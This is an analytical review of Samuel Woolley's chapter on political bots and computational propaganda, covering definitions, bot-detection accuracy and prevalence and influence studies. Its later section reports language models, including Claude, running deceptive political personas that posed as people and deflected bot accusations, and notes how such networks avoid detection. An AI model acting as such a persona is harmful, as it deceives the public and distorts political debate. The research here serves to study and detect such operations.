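# Samuel Woolley's "Bots and Computational Propaganda" (2020): definitions, evidence and later use

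## What the chapter is and how it defines bots and computational propaganda

Bots are programs that perform tasks online automatically. Many do unseen maintenance work, such as indexing web pages for search engines. Others run social media accounts that pass for people. Researchers have reported such accounts in political campaigns in many countries, beginning with the 2010 US Senate race in Massachusetts. In *Bots and Computational Propaganda* (2020), Samuel Woolley reviews academic research on this political use. He also covers "computational propaganda", a broader term for attempts to manipulate public opinion with social media, automation and data, usually with people doing part of the work.

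Woolley received a doctorate in communication from the University of Washington in 2018. According to his *Academic Curriculum Vitae* (2024), he co-founded the Computational Propaganda Research Project at the Oxford Internet Institute, directed its research from 2015 to 2017, and was an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin when the chapter appeared. Since 2024 he has held a chair in disinformation studies at the University of Pittsburgh. He therefore reviews a field whose central term his own project defined, and his name appears on ten entries in the chapter's reference list.

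### The book and the type of review

The chapter is the fifth of thirteen in *Social Media and Democracy*, edited by Nathaniel Persily of Stanford University and Joshua Tucker of New York University. As they explain in their *Introduction*, the first half reviews research on disinformation, polarization, hate speech, bots, political advertising and the news media, and the second half surveys proposals for reform, including changes to platforms' legal liability and transparency rules. They combined the two because they feared that untested "folk theories" about technology were producing misguided reforms, and they wanted the reviews to help base policy on evidence. The chapter's definitions therefore matter more than they might in a purely academic survey, since legislators may borrow them.

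Woolley divides his chapter into five parts. The first covers bots in general and their social uses, and the second covers political bots and attempts to detect and regulate them. The third is about bots that serve democracy, the fourth is about computational propaganda, and the fifth identifies gaps in the research. The newest works he cites date from 2019.

The chapter is a narrative review, in which Woolley selects works and arranges them into an account. A systematic review would state the databases searched, the search terms and the criteria for including studies. Woolley calls the chapter a literature review and gives none of these details. Many surveys of this type also omit them, and a young field spread over computer science, communication and political science would be awkward to search systematically. But when Woolley writes that several prominent studies support a finding, readers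 can't tell how many studies he left out or whether those studies contradicted it.

### From bot to social bot to political bot

Woolley uses "bot" as an umbrella term for automated online software, including both a few lines of code that back up a personal computer and an imposter account on Twitter. The earliest bots maintained networks, which freed engineers for work that needed more judgment.

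Because "bot" covers so many kinds of program, large estimates of bot activity are easy to misread. Woolley reports a 2015 estimate by the security firm Incapsula that bots produced around half of all online traffic, and in the next sentence he turns to the number of automated accounts on Twitter. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018), which Woolley quotes elsewhere in the chapter, had already pointed out that the bots in such estimates are web crawlers and similar programs, which visit and copy pages but don't interact with users on social platforms. Persily and Tucker repeat the figure when they summarise the chapter, and four pages later they define bots as social media accounts that produce content through automated algorithms. A reader who combined the two statements would conclude that fake accounts generate half of all internet traffic, which the estimate does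 not support.

People still confuse automated traffic in general with propaganda bots. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones struck three Russian data centers owned by the technology company Yandex, and a chart from the internet firm Cloudflare showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling almost to zero. Many social media users, and President Volodymyr Zelensky, took this to mean that the strikes had silenced Russian propaganda accounts. Facciani (2026) reports in *The Russian Bots Didn't Disappear. So Why Did the Internet Feel Nicer?* that the chart mostly tracked web crawlers, and that researchers who looked at social media directly found no clear drop in the conversations that had supposedly gone quiet.

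Woolley uses "social bots" for a narrower category of bots that face the public and can communicate. He traces the category back to chatbot experiments on ARPANET, the precursor to the public internet, and to Internet Relay Chat rooms. A later example is Tay, the Twitter chatbot that Microsoft built to learn from other users. Woolley gives "chat bots" as another name for social bots. Gorwa and Guilbeault distinguish the two, because a chatbot holds a dialogue and often identifies itself as a program, while most social bots at the time posted fixed messages or copied other users' posts and could not hold a conversation.

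Woolley defines political bots, a still narrower category, as automated social media accounts, "often built to look and act like real people", whose purpose is to manipulate public opinion. They can add likes to a politician's posts, spread partisan or false stories, or harass journalists. The word "often" makes this definition looser than the one in *Political Communication, Computational Propaganda, and Autonomous Agents* (2016), where Woolley and Howard included the imitation of real people in the definition. Under the 2020 version, an account openly labelled as a bot could still qualify if its owner meant it to manipulate public opinion.

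Woolley then lists six varieties of political bot.

| Type | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Listener bot | Monitors sites and databases and passes on what it finds | A script that alerts a campaign whenever a rival's name comes up (an illustration; Woolley gives no case) |
| Spambot | Generates noise | Accounts in online conversations about Italian politics |
| Wiki-edit bot | Watches for politicians' edits to Wikipedia and posts about them | Twitter accounts that publicised edits by government employees in Canada |
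| Sleeper bot | Sits almost unused for years to look established, then becomes active at a key political event | Accounts on Twitter around the 2016 US election |
| Troll bot | Harasses people, or draws traffic from one cause to another | Accounts in the Twitter debate over Brexit |
| Honeypot bot | Attracts particular users or other bots | Decoys that researchers set up to protect online communities from spammers |

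The list sorts bots by what they do, and some of the entries fit poorly under a definition based on manipulation. A listener bot doesn't manipulate anyone by listening, though its owner may use what it gathers to do so. The honeypots in the study Woolley cites were set up to catch spammers. Wiki-edit bots exist to expose officials, which most people would call accountability. However, Woolley and Howard note a finding by Heather Ford and colleagues that these bots give an unduly negative picture of what governments contribute to Wikipedia.

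### Two wordings of "computational propaganda"

Woolley defines computational propaganda twice, eight pages apart, and credits both definitions to the same 2016 article he wrote with Philip Howard, then at the University of Oxford. In the first definition, computational propaganda combines algorithms and automation with "human curation" to deliberately spread misleading information on social media. In the second, it is an "assemblage of social media platforms, autonomous agents, and big data" tasked with manipulating public opinion.

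The article contains only the assemblage wording. The misleading-information wording appears a year later in Woolley and Howard's *Computational Propaganda Worldwide* (2017), a summary of nine country studies from the Oxford project. Woolley and Howard credited it there to their own 2016 work, so the chapter may have repeated an old error. Their abstract for *Computational Propaganda* (2018) returned to the assemblage wording and added algorithms. A year later, Bradshaw and Howard's *The Global Disinformation Order* (2019) referred to algorithms, automation and big data that "shape public life", without mentioning manipulation or falsehood.

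The definitions can classify the same campaign differently. Suppose a campaign runs 5,000 automated accounts, each posing as an ordinary voter, and has them all post the correct official unemployment figure on the same morning. Under the assemblage wording this is computational propaganda, because automated agents are working over a platform to sway opinion. Under the misleading-information wording it is not, at least if "information" means the content of the posts. One could reasonably answer that the accounts themselves mislead, since they imply 5,000 concerned voters who do not exist. But the deception then lies in the sender's identity rather than in the message, and a researcher who looks for computational propaganda by fact-checking posts would miss the operation.

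Other activity fits the misleading-information wording, which doesn't require a link to politics or public opinion, but not the assemblage wording. For example, automated accounts that advertise a worthless diet pill with false claims distribute misleading information on purpose. The misleading-information wording is also the only one of the two that includes people, as "human curation". Their absence from the assemblage wording is odd because Woolley and Howard concluded in 2017, from the Oxford project's research, that the most powerful campaigns had bots and human trolls working together.

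The assemblage wording better fits the research Woolley reviews, provided it is expanded to include people. Much of that research counts automated accounts but does little to assess whether their posts were true. Woolley says that computational propaganda is still propaganda, but on a larger scale, because it can reach more people and software does more of the work. Early studies looked mainly at governments, militaries and well-funded campaigns. By the time of the chapter, he writes, ordinary citizens and activists were using the same tools.

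### Where the definitions give trouble

Woolley lists "sock puppets" among the other names for political bots, which he has just defined as automated. The synonym contradicts that definition, because a sock puppet is a false online identity that a person usually runs by hand. He could defend it as a report of how people talk. Gorwa and Guilbeault observe that many writers do use "sockpuppet" for automated accounts as well, and that journalists used "Russian trolls" and "Russian bots" interchangeably after the 2016 US election. They propose reserving "sockpuppet" for manually controlled accounts and calling automated accounts social bots.

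The distinction affects which countermeasures are likely to work. The Internet Research Agency, a company near St Petersburg with links to the Russian government, reportedly employed hundreds of people to post under invented names. Most of the Twitter bots for sale at the time, by contrast, depended on the platform's programming interface, which lets outside software post. Tighter rules on that interface would probably have hurt the bot sellers badly without affecting the agency's paid writers.

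Cyborg accounts are run by a person and a program together. Woolley says these mixed accounts are harder to detect than bots alone, but he doesn't define where the category begins or ends. Gorwa and Guilbeault doubt that anyone has. They ask whether a person who schedules posts in advance is a cyborg, and what to call a BBC account that posts automatically with occasional help from staff.

In a second apparent contradiction, Woolley defines political bots as manipulative but also writes that "not all political uses of social bots are malicious or focused on control". The two statements can both be true. A social bot that reminds people to register to vote has a political use, but it is not a "political bot" because it manipulates no one. Woolley seems to intend this reading, since he later contrasts beneficial bots with "their political bot counterparts", although his own list of types is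 inconsistent with it because it includes wiki-edit bots. The reading also makes political bots hard to identify, because manipulation depends on purpose. Researchers cannot determine an account's purpose from its posting record, and even automation is difficult to establish from outside.

Gorwa and Guilbeault's paper examines this kind of confusion, and Woolley quotes their view that much of the difficulty in making policy on bots comes from "multiple forms of ambiguity". They show that different groups have used the word for very different things. People who build search engines meant crawlers. Security researchers meant home computers that criminals had taken over to send spam or overload websites. Social scientists, who adopted the word late, meant automated Twitter accounts. Gorwa and Guilbeault's typology also includes sock puppets and cyborgs.

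They argue that researchers need to know what something is before they can investigate whether it is present. One published experiment described its accounts as bots although the experimenter ran them by hand. If a second team counts only accounts run by software, the two sets of results cannot be combined or compared.

Gorwa and Guilbeault discuss two bills from 2018, one in California and one from Senator Dianne Feinstein, that would have made social media companies label every bot account. Such a law needs a clear definition of a bot, which the research had not supplied. A definition that is too broad would include customer-service programs and automatic news feeds. A vague one is riskier, because governments already dismiss critics as "bots", and a platform could use it to remove almost any account that someone in power dislikes. Since bots change too quickly for a final set of definitions,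 Gorwa and Guilbeault suggest asking how a given system works, what it can do, and what people use it for.

Woolley accepts the diagnosis and blames the failure of many policies on unclear ideas about what counts as bot traffic and whether all of it is a problem. But he does not apply the three questions to his own terms, which would have resolved most of the difficulties above. "Sock puppet" describes how an account works, "listener bot" describes what it can do, and "political bot" describes what it is for.

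### Bots for democratic good

Woolley gives a full part of the chapter to bots that inform people or bring them together, which is unusual in writing on this subject and one of the chapter's better features. News bots get the most space. The *Los Angeles Times* used Quakebot to write and publish earthquake reports automatically. Tetyana Lokot and Nicholas Diakopoulos studied a sample of news bots on Twitter and found limits in commentary and opinion writing and in accountability for what the bots publish. Some commentators feared for reporters' jobs, but Woolley cites Carl-Gustav Linden's study of three newsrooms, in which automation took over repetitive tasks and left journalists free for other work.

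Politibot ran on the messaging service Telegram during the 2016 Spanish election and sent its users relevant news. More than 70 percent of users were satisfied with it. This is modest evidence, because people who sign up for a political news service are likely to be interested already, and their satisfaction does not show that they learned anything or voted differently. Woolley does not give the number of respondents or compare Politibot with an ordinary news app.

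Tim Hwang, Iain Pearce and Max Nanis propose a more ambitious role for bots, as a social "prosthesis" or scaffolding that looks for what people in separate networks have in common and then introduces them to each other. Drawing on experiments with bots on social media, they argue that bots could also take on some of the burden of difficult conversations online. Woolley cautions that someone who wants to control people could use the same ability to connect them. The Oxford project was also guarded about helpful bots. Woolley and Howard reported that some bots in Canada were meant to provide a public service, but that their overall effect was uncertain.

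### Manufacturing consensus

Woolley's term "manufacturing consensus" means inflating numbers online to create an illusion of popularity, which news coverage may then reinforce. He considers this a central tactic of computational propaganda, and he developed the concept in his doctoral dissertation on the 2016 US election.

A candidate's post might normally draw 200 likes. If a supporter uses 2,000 automated accounts to like and share it, the post will display 2,200. The platform's software, which promotes whatever is attracting attention, may then add the topic to its list of trends, where people who have never followed the candidate see it. A reporter who notices the trend may write that the candidate is surging online. Readers then see two apparently independent signs of support, the like count and the article, although the article is based on the count. Some of them may start to take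 the candidate more seriously and add real likes.

Nobody in this sequence has to write anything false about the candidate or an opponent. This is another reason to prefer the assemblage wording, since the tactic Woolley regards as central would be hard to fit under a definition based on misleading content. The tactic is closely related to astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support, but Woolley's concept includes a role for the press. He says supporters of both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton used bots in 2016 to suggest widespread grassroots support, plant ideas in the news and influence trending topics. He finds similar techniques in Mexico, Ecuador, Venezuela and Brazil, and dates the earliest uses to 2007.

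Account data can show that a count was inflated, the first step in the sequence, but not whether a reporter relied on it or a reader took it as a sign of real support. The concept depends on those later steps.

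## Evidence that bots are present in political discussion

Most of the evidence Woolley cites for political bots comes from Twitter, where researchers could collect public posts in bulk. His main counts come from three studies. *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion* (Bessi and Ferrara, 2016) covers the weeks around that year's presidential debates. *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election* (Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley, 2016) covers the first nine days of November. *Detecting Bots on Russian Political Twitter* (Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues, 2017) covers discussion of Russian politics in 2014 and 2015.

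| Study | Data | Test for automation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessi and Ferrara | 20.7 million tweets by nearly 2.8 million users | Score above 0.5 from BotOrNot, a detector later renamed Botometer | About 400,000 bots, with 3.8 million tweets (19 percent) |
| Kollanyi and colleagues | 18.9 million tweets by 3.7 million users | At least 50 posts a day with election hashtags | 4,160 accounts, with 17.9 percent of tweets |
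| Stukal and colleagues | About 15 million tweets by 230,000 accounts | Several classifiers trained on accounts that people had labelled | More than half of tweets on most days |

### Two counts from the 2016 US election

Woolley quotes the figure of 400,000 bots correctly, but it is an extrapolation, and most of those accounts were never tested. Twitter limited how much account data outside software could request, so Bessi and Ferrara tested only the 50,000 most active accounts, about 2 percent of the total. BotOrNot gave 7,183 of them, or 14.4 percent, a score above 0.5, and applying that share to all 2.78 million accounts gives 400,000. Bessi and Ferrara extrapolated the tweet figure in the same way. The 7,183 accounts had posted 2.3 million of the tested group's 12.6 million tweets, or 18.5 percent, and that share of all 20.7 million tweets is 3.8 million.

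This extrapolation is unreliable because the busiest 2 percent of accounts probably include a higher share of bots than the rest, which posted about three tweets each. Bessi and Ferrara themselves list incessant posting among the strongest signs of a bot. Without the extrapolation, they found 7,183 suspected bots that produced 11 percent of the conversation, which is still a lot for so few accounts. Ferrara and other colleagues later studied a larger collection from the same five weeks, with 43 million posts by 5.7 million users. They estimated that 4.9 percent of liberal users and 6.2 percent of conservative users were bots, a little over a third of the earlier rate.

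Instead of using a trained detector, Kollanyi and colleagues called an account highly automated if it posted at least 50 times a day with one of the election hashtags they followed, which meant 450 posts over the nine days. Anyone can apply and check this rule, but it misses bots that post less often and can include an enthusiastic person who retweets all day. They acknowledge both problems and think some of the 4,160 accounts it identified were probably not bots. The rule is most convincing for the most active accounts, since the top 20 averaged over 1,300 tweets a day, almost one a minute around the clock.

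Woolley writes that bots supporting Trump outnumbered those supporting Clinton by five to one. The study behind this figure, which he co-wrote, gives that ratio for tweets, not bots. Highly automated accounts posted 22.9 percent of the 10.4 million tweets that had only pro-Trump hashtags and 13.6 percent of the 3.6 million that had only pro-Clinton ones, or about 2.4 million against 0.5 million. Much of the gap exists because pro-Trump hashtags were almost three times as common overall. Hashtags are also a rough guide to loyalty, because the study counted #Trump as pro-Trump and #Hillary as pro-Clinton, though a candidate's opponents could use either.

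Both studies attribute just under a fifth of tweets to bots, but one attributes those tweets to 400,000 accounts and the other to 4,160. The different weeks and hashtags they cover can hardly explain a hundredfold difference. The evidence that a small group of very busy accounts produced a large part of the conversation is stronger than the evidence that software ran all of those accounts.

### Russian political Twitter

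Woolley says that automated accounts produced "up to 50 percent" of the traffic among accounts tweeting about Russian politics. This understates the result, since Stukal and colleagues found that the bots' share exceeded 50 percent on most days. According to New York University's summary of the research, *How do you spot a Russian bot?* (2017), nearly 63,000 of the 93,000 accounts active in both study periods were bots.

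The team explained its method in a later memo, *The Use of Twitter Bots in Russian Political Communication* (Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues, 2019). They hired native Russian speakers who were studying social science to judge whether accounts were bots. At least five students judged each account, and the team kept only the accounts on which the students largely agreed. The team then used more than 1,000 labelled accounts to train the classifiers, which relied on over four dozen characteristics, including the device used for each tweet and the regularity of the gaps between tweets. Training on Russian accounts was an advantage over applying a general tool. But the labels depend on the students' judgment, so a bot disguised well enough to fool them could also fool the classifiers.

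Many of these bots had no obvious connection with the Russian government. In a collection that ran to 2018, Stukal and colleagues predicted that over 450,000 of 1.88 million accounts were bots, and had enough tweets to judge the politics of about 120,000. Of those, about 27 percent supported the Kremlin, 46 percent were neutral, and the rest backed the Russian opposition or criticised Russia's part in the conflict in Ukraine. The neutral group included accounts that just posted news headlines. Under Woolley's definition, a headline feed is a political bot only if its owner means to manipulate opinion. The team suspected that some owners wanted to push particular news sites up the search rankings, but could not confirm it. The Russian data are therefore good evidence of automation but weaker evidence of political bots as Woolley defines them.

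### The chapter's general figures

Woolley also gives three figures for bots or fake accounts in general. None of them counts political accounts.

Incapsula originally estimated that bots made up 48.5 percent of online traffic in 2015. Its parent company, Imperva (2015), based the estimate on 19 billion visits over 90 days. According to MarketingProfs' *How Much Web Traffic Comes From Bots*, the visits were to 35,000 websites belonging to Incapsula's clients, and the bots' share ranged from 39.7 percent on the busiest sites to 85.4 percent on the least visited. The overall average therefore depends heavily on which sites had hired Incapsula.

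Woolley says that as many as 20 million Twitter accounts were bots in 2014, but the article he cites is titled *Twitter reports 23 million users are actually 'bots'* (Pulliam-Moore, 2014). Pulliam-Moore and other journalists took the larger number from a quarterly report to regulators, in which Twitter estimated that up to 8.5 percent of active users had apps that "may have automatically contacted our servers for regular updates" (quoted in Vaas, 2014). An app that fetches new posts for a person to read would fit that description. According to Marketing-Interactive, Twitter told reporters that "bots" was the wrong word for these users. So even the corrected figure of 23 million is not a count of bots.

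In 2017 Twitter estimated that spam accounts made up less than 5 percent of its monthly users, while Woolley said the share could be as high as 20 percent (*Scrutiny Over Fake Accounts Turns From Facebook to Twitter*, The Wall Street Journal, 2017).

The third figure is for Facebook. Woolley writes that in 2018 the company reported 3–4 percent of its accounts, or around 50 million, as fake, and he cites a filing for the third quarter of 2017. But Facebook had slightly more than 2 billion monthly users, so 3–4 percent would be at least 60 million. In the 2017 filing, the estimate was 2–3 percent, which matches 50 million, and the company raised it to 3–4 percent in the annual report it filed in early 2018. Woolley seems to have combined the two reports. Facebook's false accounts also included personal profiles that people had set up for a business or a pet, so the figure did not measure automation.

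### How a bot detector works

Most bot detectors are trained on accounts that people have already labelled as bots or humans. A researcher records features of each account, such as its age, posting times and ratio of followers to accounts followed. Software then looks for combinations of features that separate the two groups.

Botometer, the most widely used detector, draws on over 1,000 features, according to a review by the Social Science Research Council. It uses a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts accounts through a series of simple tests, which might include whether an account still has the default profile picture and then whether it retweets more than it writes. The more trees that classify an account as a bot, the higher its score. The researcher then chooses a cutoff and counts every account above it as a bot. A higher cutoff wrongly flags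 fewer people but misses more bots.

Some detectors need no labelled examples. DeBot, for instance, searches for groups of accounts whose activity rises and falls together. It can find types of bot that nobody has labelled yet, but it may miss a bot that acts alone.

When bots are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can flag far more accounts than there are bots. If 500 of 10,000 accounts are bots, a detector that catches 90 percent of bots and wrongly flags 10 percent of humans will flag 450 bots and 950 humans. About two-thirds of the 1,400 flagged accounts will belong to people, and a researcher who counts them all as bots will report 14 percent instead of the true 5 percent.

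If *p* is the true share of bots, *s* the share of bots the detector catches and *f* the share of humans it wrongly flags, then the reported share is

*r* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives a correction:

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the example, this gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05, the right answer. The correction works only if the researcher knows the detector's error rates for the population under study. If the detector wrongly flagged 14 percent of humans instead of 10, it would also flag 14 percent of a sample with no bots.

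Bessi and Ferrara cite an accuracy above 95 percent for BotOrNot. If it misclassified exactly 5 percent of bots and 5 percent of humans, then in a sample of 10,000 accounts that included 500 bots, it would flag 475 bots and 475 people. A high score on a test set with thousands of known bots therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate count in an election discussion, where the proportion of bots may be much lower and the accounts may look different.

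### Tests of Botometer

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, ran Botometer on accounts they were confident were human or automated. The humans included 532 German members of parliament and 516 members of the US Congress. The bots included 935 accounts, most of which identified themselves as automated, and 27 that posted in German. They also used 1,747 human and 826 bot accounts labelled by Botometer's developers. They found the scores imprecise, especially in German. Scores for the same account also changed over time, so even a cautious cutoff produced both false positives and missed bots. Politicians are unusual users whose staff may schedule posts, so the error rate for ordinary people could differ, but the self-declared bots should have been easy to identify.

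Another way to test detectors is to see whether they agree. In *Bot, or not?* (2021), Martini and colleagues compared the trained detectors Botometer and Tweetbotornot with a posting-rate rule, using 122,884 accounts from political discussions in five Western democracies. All three methods found bots in every discussion, but their results differed greatly, so a researcher's choice of tool could determine whether a debate appeared to have many bots or few. Martini and colleagues add that combining the tools doesn't solve the problem, because agreement between them doesn't prove that an account is automated.

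Gallwitz and Kreil made the most sweeping criticism of such studies in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022). They inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots and found none that were. Most of the accounts clearly belonged to people who used Twitter in ordinary ways. Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that the accounts studied in Botometer-based research were false positives. This is strong evidence against the counts they checked, but it can't show that Twitter had no social bots. Twitter may have suspended the most obvious ones before anyone inspected them, and a well-disguised bot would also look ordinary.

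Botometer's developers agree that the tool makes mistakes but dispute how researchers should use it. In *Botometer 101* (2022), Yang, Ferrara and Menczer warn that no single cutoff suits every study. They recommend comparing the distribution of scores between groups of accounts, and using a language-independent score for accounts that don't post in English. They had also added a second measure, which estimates the probability that an account is automated, given how common bots are. This addresses the problem in the worked example, but it requires an estimate of how common bots are, which is what a prevalence study is trying to find. The advice is sensible, but many of the counts in Woolley's chapter come from studies that used a single cutoff.

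Later estimates differ. *(Re)shaping online narratives* (2022) attributes at least 22–24 percent of tweets about Donald Trump's first impeachment to bots. *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024) combines Botometer with its own trained models and classifies 48 percent of 93,499 accounts as bots. In *A global comparison of social media bot and human characteristics* (2025), Ng and Carley estimate that about 20 percent of users discussing global events are bots, using data on events such as the pandemic and the 2020 US election. Bots may be more common in some discussions than in others, but the methods also differ, and these studies can't separate the two explanations.

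Recent reviews can make old estimates look current. Rodič (2025), in *Social Media Bot Detection Research*, repeats an estimate that 9–15 percent of accounts are bots. The Social Science Research Council traces the same range to a 2017 study of English-language Twitter.

### What interviews and case studies add

Some of the best evidence for political bots comes from people who ran them, worked alongside them or became their targets. Woolley draws on *State-Sponsored Trolling* (2018), for which Monaco and Nyss spent more than two years on research, including interviews and fieldwork in more than eight countries. They describe governments that harass journalists, activists and opposition politicians online, in some cases using teams inside the government and bots to increase the volume. They distinguish campaigns that a government carries out itself from those it directs, encourages or merely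 exploits. Researchers can rarely make this distinction from account data, because an employee's posts and an unpaid supporter's can look the same.

Bradshaw and Howard took a broader approach with their inventories of "cyber troops", meaning government, military or party teams that manipulate public opinion online. They found evidence of these teams in 28 countries in 2017 and 70 in 2019. The increase partly reflects closer attention from journalists and researchers, whose reports supplied much of the evidence. The inventories also count each country once, whether it has a few part-time staff or thousands of people.

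Interviews and documents can establish that someone set out to manipulate opinion and how they organised the work, but not what proportion of a discussion was automated. Fieldworkers also choose countries where they expect to find manipulation, and people who sell bot services have a reason to exaggerate.

Account data can sometimes give indirect evidence of a bot's purpose. In a later study of 1,516 pro-government Russian bots, Stukal and colleagues found that the accounts tweeted more during large street protests or when opposition activists were unusually active online, as Tech Policy Press reports in *Researchers detail use of bots to quash Russian opposition, cheerlead for Putin*. That pattern is hard to explain if the bots were only posting headlines.

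### Emotion, humour and accounts run by language models

Woolley argues that people can spot bots more easily than accounts run jointly by a bot and a person, because even the most sophisticated bots have trouble with emotion, humour and sarcasm. One experiment supports the view that mixed accounts are hard to catch. In *Social Bots*, Grimme, Preuss and colleagues (2017) created 30 Twitter accounts with fake profiles. Software chose whom to follow, when to post and when to "sleep", while people wrote the posts. BotOrNot gave the 27 accounts that ran throughout scores between 37 and 60 percent. It would have caught 11 of them at the cutoff Bessi and Ferrara used. The accounts scored higher on average than ordinary users, but not by enough to identify any one of them with confidence. The experiment had no fully automated accounts for comparison, so it doesn't show that those would have been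 easier to find.

The reason Woolley gives is less convincing, even for the bots of 2016. Detectors relied heavily on profiles and patterns of activity. For the Russian bots, the best clue was whether a tweet came from a phone or from the web. Many bots didn't need to understand humour, because they repeated what people had written. Stukal and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the tweets from pro-Kremlin bots were retweets. The argument works better for bots that tried to hold a conversation. Bessi and Ferrara found that people replied to other people about ten times as often as to bots.

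Grimme and colleagues had people write the posts because software at the time could not produce convincing text. Language models can now write such text. In *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025), Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used its model Claude to run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X (formerly Twitter). Claude wrote comments and decided when an account should comment, like or share. The operator had instructed the personas to answer accusations of being bots with humour and sarcasm, the abilities that Woolley expected to give people an advantage.

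People are not good at recognising such accounts. In *LLMs Among Us* (2024), Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner had participants discuss politics on the social network Mastodon with a mix of people and language models. The participants knew that bots were present, but they correctly judged whether another user was a bot or a human only 42 percent of the time, worse than a coin toss.

Software that examines only the text also has trouble identifying bots. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2024), Yang and Menczer describe a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT. They found it because some accounts had mistakenly posted the model's stock refusals. Tools for detecting machine-written text could not reliably distinguish these accounts from human ones, although the way the accounts followed and replied to each other revealed the network. Most of the activity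 promoted suspicious websites, but a political operator could use the same methods. Schroeder and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring for unusual coordination between accounts in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026).

Coordination is a less useful clue when an operator runs only a few accounts or gives each one a different schedule and style. The known cases are also weak evidence of how common these accounts are. Anthropic could see its own customer's activity, and Yang and Menczer benefited from an operator's carelessness, but neither had a representative sample of political accounts. Such samples have been harder to collect since X restricted researchers' access to its data in 2023.

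## Evidence that bots change what people see, think or vote for

Woolley writes that research showing large-scale offline effects of bots "remains slim", and cites *Social Media, Political Polarization, and Political Disinformation* (2018), a review that Joshua Tucker, one of the book's editors, wrote with colleagues. He adds that few researchers have connected bots directly to election results. Researchers have had more success finding out who shares bot content and why.

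His introduction is more confident. He quotes Bessi and Ferrara on three problems that bots "can create": suspicious accounts may gain influence, the conversation may become more polarized, and false information may spread further. He then writes that other prominent studies have since "vindicated" these findings. But the quoted passage describes what bots can do. Bessi and Ferrara measured how much suspected bots posted and how other accounts responded, not whether anyone's opinions changed. Of the three works Woolley names in support, only one is an experiment on polarization, and he attributes it to the wrong paper.

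For a bot's post to affect an election directly, people have to see it, some of them have to change their beliefs, and some of those have to vote differently or stay at home. Most people who see the post won't get as far as changing their vote. In an invented example, a million people scroll past a post, 100,000 read it, 1,000 change their minds and 100 change their votes. The number of bot posts is therefore not a measure of how many votes changed. In manufacturing consensus, bots can also influence voters who never see a bot's post.

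### Who sees and shares bot posts

Some of the best evidence that bot posts reach people comes from Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018), in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*. They collected 13.6 million tweets that linked to articles from 120 unreliable websites between May 2016 and March 2017. Botometer labelled 6 percent of a sample of the accounts as bots, and those accounts posted 31 percent of the tweets. Accounts that were likely bots were most common in the first few seconds after an article appeared, and they tended to mention users with many followers. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets, each linking to the same false claim about illegal votes.

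People retweeted these links from likely bots almost as often as from other people. This is evidence for the second step, because people have to see a post to share it, although many share articles they haven't read.

Shao and colleagues also argue that bots helped articles go viral, which is harder to establish. Human sharing rose more than proportionally with bot sharing, but that could also happen if bots picked articles that were already attracting attention. When the team simulated removing accounts from the retweet network one at a time, removing those most likely to be bots sharply reduced the spread of these links. The simulation assumes that people who got a link from a bot would not have found it elsewhere. The most influential accounts in the network were unlikely to be bots.

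Woolley's next example is the 2017 referendum on Catalan independence. *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems* (Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico, 2018) labelled nearly a third of the accounts discussing it on Twitter as bots and attributed 23.6 percent of the posts to them. Human accounts were on average 1.8 times as central to the network as bots, but the bots directed much of their activity at the best-connected people. Woolley concludes that the bots exposed influential people to inflammatory and extreme views.

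The data support a weaker conclusion. About three-quarters of the interactions from bots to humans were retweets. When a bot retweets a politician, the bot's followers see the politician's post, but the politician sees nothing new. Most of the rest were mentions, which can show the person mentioned something new, but someone with a huge following may never read them. The team also had people read 2,413 tweets and found that the bots mainly promoted news headlines from prominent accounts. There were exceptions, such as the associations around a hashtag that translates as "they are beasts", which only bots posted.

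De Domenico returned to the referendum in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (González-Bailón and De Domenico, 2021), which also covered the Yellow Vest protests in France. The study divided accounts that behaved like bots into those verified by Twitter and those that were not. The verified accounts, which included news organisations, journalists and public figures, made up less than 1 percent of all accounts but received by far the most retweets per account. Unverified bots made up about 40 percent of all accounts. After the researchers controlled for followers and activity, these bots were only slightly more central than ordinary human accounts.

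A study that doesn't make this distinction could count a newspaper's automated feed as a bot and credit bots with the newspaper's influence. González-Bailón and De Domenico also tested whether bots distorted which news outlets people saw. More bots retweeted the outlets that were more prominent on Twitter than on the wider web, but so did more people, and the bots' share was no higher than for other outlets.

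Bots could also gain attention without retweets. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Twitter Bots May Not Be as Influential as You Think*, the researchers say further studies would have to check whether bots have more effect by hijacking hashtags or gaming the ranking of content. Manufacturing consensus works in much the same way, so the 2021 results don't rule it out.

### Who shared Russian content

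In *Who Falls for Online Political Manipulation?* (2018), which Woolley cites, Badawy, Lerman and Ferrara studied the people who passed on Russian content in 2016. They searched election tweets for accounts that the US Congress had listed as Russian trolls and found 221. Of all users in the data, 40,224 (0.7 percent) had retweeted these accounts. About 95 percent of these users were conservative, and political ideology was the best predictor of who retweeted the trolls.

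Badawy and colleagues point out that many of the trolls' tweets were aimed at conservatives. The data therefore contain little about how liberals would have reacted to a similar effort, and they don't show that conservatives are easier to fool. Three accounts received 89 percent of the retweets, and the most successful, TEN_GOP, used the initials of the Republican Party. Sharing is also a narrower measure than exposure. *Characterizing the 2016 Russian IRA Influence Campaign* (2018), which uses a different collection of 13 million posts, reports that users from across the political spectrum were exposed to the trolls.

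The Congressional list covers Russian troll accounts, whether people or software ran them, so the study is only partly about bots. Some of the sharers may also have been bots, since sharers had a higher average Botometer score than other users. Badawy and colleagues say that they do not discuss what effect the trolls had before the election.

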